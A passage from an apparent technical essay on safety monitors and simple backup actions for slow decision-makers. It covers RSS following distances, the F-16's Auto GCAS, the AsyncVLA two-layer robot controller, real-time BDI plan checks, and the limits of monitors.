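In RT-SAFE, Claude Fable 5.1 took 5.8 s per decision. A car that relied on such a model to start braking would need a gap of about 250 m. If a simple monitor beneath the model applied the rule instead, $\rho$ would be the monitor's response time, and the required gap would not depend on how long the model took.

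### What the formula assumes about other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that cars that all follow RSS don't collide. The proof assumes that the cars measure positions and speeds correctly, that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and that the rear car can always brake at $b_{\min}$. The result is very sensitive to the braking figures:

| Assumption | Safe distance, 0.5 s | Safe distance, 1.5 s |
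|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 73.4 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 40.3 m |
| The rear car manages only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m | 139.5 m |
| The front car hits a lorry and stops dead | 65.4 m | 98.4 m |

RSS doesn't specify which row to use. A car that assumes equal brakes can drive in dense traffic but may hit the car in front if that car has better tyres. If it prepares for the last two rows instead, other drivers would keep filling the gap it leaves, and it would have to drop back each time.

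Koopman, Osyk and Weast made a similar criticism in 2019 in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They argued that allowing for the worst case in such variations could make a car much less able to drive normally, and that in some situations safety can't be guaranteed.

RSS also defines safety partly in terms of blame. If another driver cuts in 10 m ahead, the gap becomes unsafe at once and the rear car must respond, but the rear car isn't at fault if it can't stop in time. This definition is useful to a court or an insurer, but a passenger can still be in a crash even if the car follows every rule.

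### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter monitors a human pilot's flying to prevent crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force estimates that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

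The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The monitor predicts the same manoeuvre that the backup performs, so it only needs to check whether this one escape would still work.

The monitor has to calculate the lowest height at which a recovery can begin. In a hypothetical dive, an aircraft descends at 45° and 200 m/s, needs 1 s to roll upright, and then pulls up along an arc with a radius of 1,000 m. It loses 141 m during the roll and 293 m during the pull-up, so the recovery has to begin at least 434 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

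A larger margin would be safer in this dive, but fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. If the system acted 2 s earlier, it would take over at about 717 m and interrupt every attack in which the pilot meant to pull up at 600 m. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots would also have good reason to switch off a system that interrupted their attacks.

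In its first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack. Amy Burns, who managed the programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it "kicked on at the very last possible second".

Auto GCAS waits while the backup can still succeed and acts just before it would be too late. In Tempe, Uber's system began its one-second wait when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision.

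### Saves and a failure

Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Warnings also sounded in the cockpit. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger in time but could not control the student's aircraft.

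In two more cases in 2020, the pilots had also passed out, and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Both pages are undated, so the higher figure may be newer. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this type. Confirming that estimate would require a count of the crashes the system missed as well as the saves.

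On 6 May 2023, an F-16 crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as it was entering cloud. The fault disabled Auto GCAS and the related function that lets a pilot start the recovery by hand. It also made the main horizon display unreliable without any failure warning. The standby display showed a different orientation from the main one, and the pilot could no longer tell which way was up. He ejected at 710 feet, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after take-off, with minor injuries.

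The board blamed the power loss and the weather, not Auto GCAS. But the same fault disoriented the pilot and disabled the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot, so the backup lacked the independence that any default safe action needs. Switching off was probably still better than continuing, because a system that was wrong about which way was up could have rolled the aircraft upside down and pulled it into the ground.

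### A slow model above a fast controller

Robot designers now use a similar division of labour for large AI models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements, but a large one may need to run on a remote computer, and its actions may be out of date by the time they reach the robot.

*AsyncVLA* (Hirose, Glossop and colleagues, 2026) splits control of a robot between two models. The large one has about 8 billion parameters and runs on a workstation, which the robot reaches over Wi-Fi. The small one has 76 million parameters and runs on the robot itself, choosing movements 8 times a second. It receives the large model's latest guidance, the current camera image and the older image on which the guidance was based. By comparing the two images, it can adjust for whatever has changed in between.

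Hirose and colleagues trained the small model with guidance of varying age, so that it learned not to rely on the guidance being recent. They also gave extra weight to moments when the robot had to change course suddenly, such as to avoid a pedestrian, because these were rare in the data.

Tests of the design covered ten cluttered environments, with two runs in each and a pedestrian in at least one of them. Delays between the robot and the workstation ranged from 0.28 to 6.0 s.

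| Design | Reached the goal without a collision | Collisions with pedestrians per run |
|---|---|---|
| A small model alone, on the robot | 25% | 1.00 |
| The large model alone, on the workstation | 45% | 1.05 |
| AsyncVLA, all on the workstation | 30% | 0.50 |
| Two layers, with the large model not retrained | 25% | 1.05 |
| AsyncVLA | 85% | 0.10 |

Moving the small model from the workstation to the robot raised the success rate from 30% to 85%, which is good evidence that the delay was causing the failures. But having two layers was not enough, because when only the small model was trained, the system did no better than a small model by itself. The robot followed unfamiliar spoken-style instructions slightly less well with AsyncVLA (75%) than with the large model alone (83%).

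With 20 runs per design, AsyncVLA's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The robot's top speed was 0.3 m/s, so even in 6 s it moved less than 2 m. The small model's task would be much harder on a faster robot.

Other designs address the same delay. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing driving agents run the large model only on every other step and repeat the previous command in between, so half the commands are not based on the newest observations. Its design runs a fast controller at 20 Hz beneath the slow model. *TIC-VLA* also gives its fast controller the age of the slow model's guidance, and it outperformed earlier models in simulation and on a real robot when the reasoning took several seconds.

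The fast layer in AsyncVLA is itself a trained neural network, and nobody has proved that it will stop for a person. It makes collisions rarer, whereas a Simplex backup rules them out as long as its assumptions hold. A robot could combine the two approaches by running AsyncVLA with a monitor that brakes whenever the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below a threshold.

### Checking that a plan fits before starting it

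A monitor can also reject a plan before it begins. *Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents keep explicit records of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. Ordinary BDI agents don't consider time when they choose a plan. *Real-Time BDI Agents* (Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues, 2022) adds a deadline to each goal and a check that the computer can run all of a plan's tasks on time, alongside those it has already accepted.

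For repeated tasks on one processor, a standard version of the check adds up each task's share of computing time. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's camera software needs 40 ms in every 100 ms and its steering needs 10 ms in every 50 ms, or 60% of the processor's time in total. A new plan to follow a moving trolley needs 60 ms in every 120 ms, or another 50%. The total would be 110%, so some task would eventually miss its deadline. The vehicle therefore rejects the plan, which leaves enough computing time for the camera software and steering.

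Traldi and colleagues demonstrated their version in a video game in which robots collect resources. In one scenario, the planner produced a valid plan that would take two robots 600 time units. The check showed that the fourth step needed more computing than was available, and the agent rejected the plan before starting it. This protects against incomplete action, because an agent that detects in advance that it can't finish in time can choose a smaller action.

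The check does little to reduce hesitation. It leaves out the time the agent spends searching for a plan, so an agent could deliberate past the deadline and then adopt a plan that still passes the check. In the current version, the agent also responds to outside events only after its scheduled tasks have finished. In one log, a new robot appeared at time 15 and the agent registered it at time 20. Traldi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their scenarios show that the check works as intended, but they did not measure how many missed deadlines it prevents.

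### When the monitor itself is late, wrong or not running

When detection is late, a monitor can reduce the impact speed but may not prevent the collision. If the warehouse vehicle detects the person only at 1.5 s, it is already 1 m away and outside the recoverable region. The monitor brakes at once, but the vehicle still hits the person at 1.4 m/s, compared with 1.8 m/s if the planner first takes its usual 0.3 s to decide.

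Giving the monitor its own sensor would help more, because a monitor that uses the planner's detector repeats that detector's mistakes. Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as such a monitor in Tempe. A second detector also adds false alarms.

The proof also depends on a model of how the system moves. On a wet floor, the warehouse vehicle's brakes might slow it by only 0.7 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The monitor would still not trigger the brakes until the gap was 2.2 m, and the vehicle would hit the person at almost 1 m/s. The designer can assume the weaker braking at all times, but this raises the threshold from 2.3 m to about 3.2 m and makes the vehicle stop more often on dry floors.

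Finally, the monitor and the backup have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the controller, monitor and backup share an operating system and it crashes, nothing can apply the brakes. The monitor needs a separate computer, or at least a watchdog that brakes if the monitor stops responding.

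### Duties without a verified backup

Simplex works best when stopping is safe and physics determines how long stopping takes, but it can also cover some duties to act. In the corridor example, the robot has 5 s and needs 3 s to reach either person, so a monitor could let it compare the two for up to 2 s. If the robot were still in the middle after 2 s, a backup that drives left would save one person. That backup is simple enough to verify for this corridor.

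Most duties of language-model agents don't have such a backup. An agent with access to a company's computers could switch to a read-only mode as its backup, which would stop it from deleting anything. But this wouldn't help if the agent's duty is to revoke a leaked key, because the thief could keep using the key while the agent does nothing. There is also no equation for the last moment at which revoking the key would still prevent the theft.

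If the deadline is unknown, the system can't safely wait until the last moment, as the F-16 does. If taking the simple action by mistake would do little harm, it is better to take it first and let the slower model improve on it afterwards. For example, when a user mentions an overdose, a health chatbot can show the emergency number immediately, then spend ten seconds working out what else to say.
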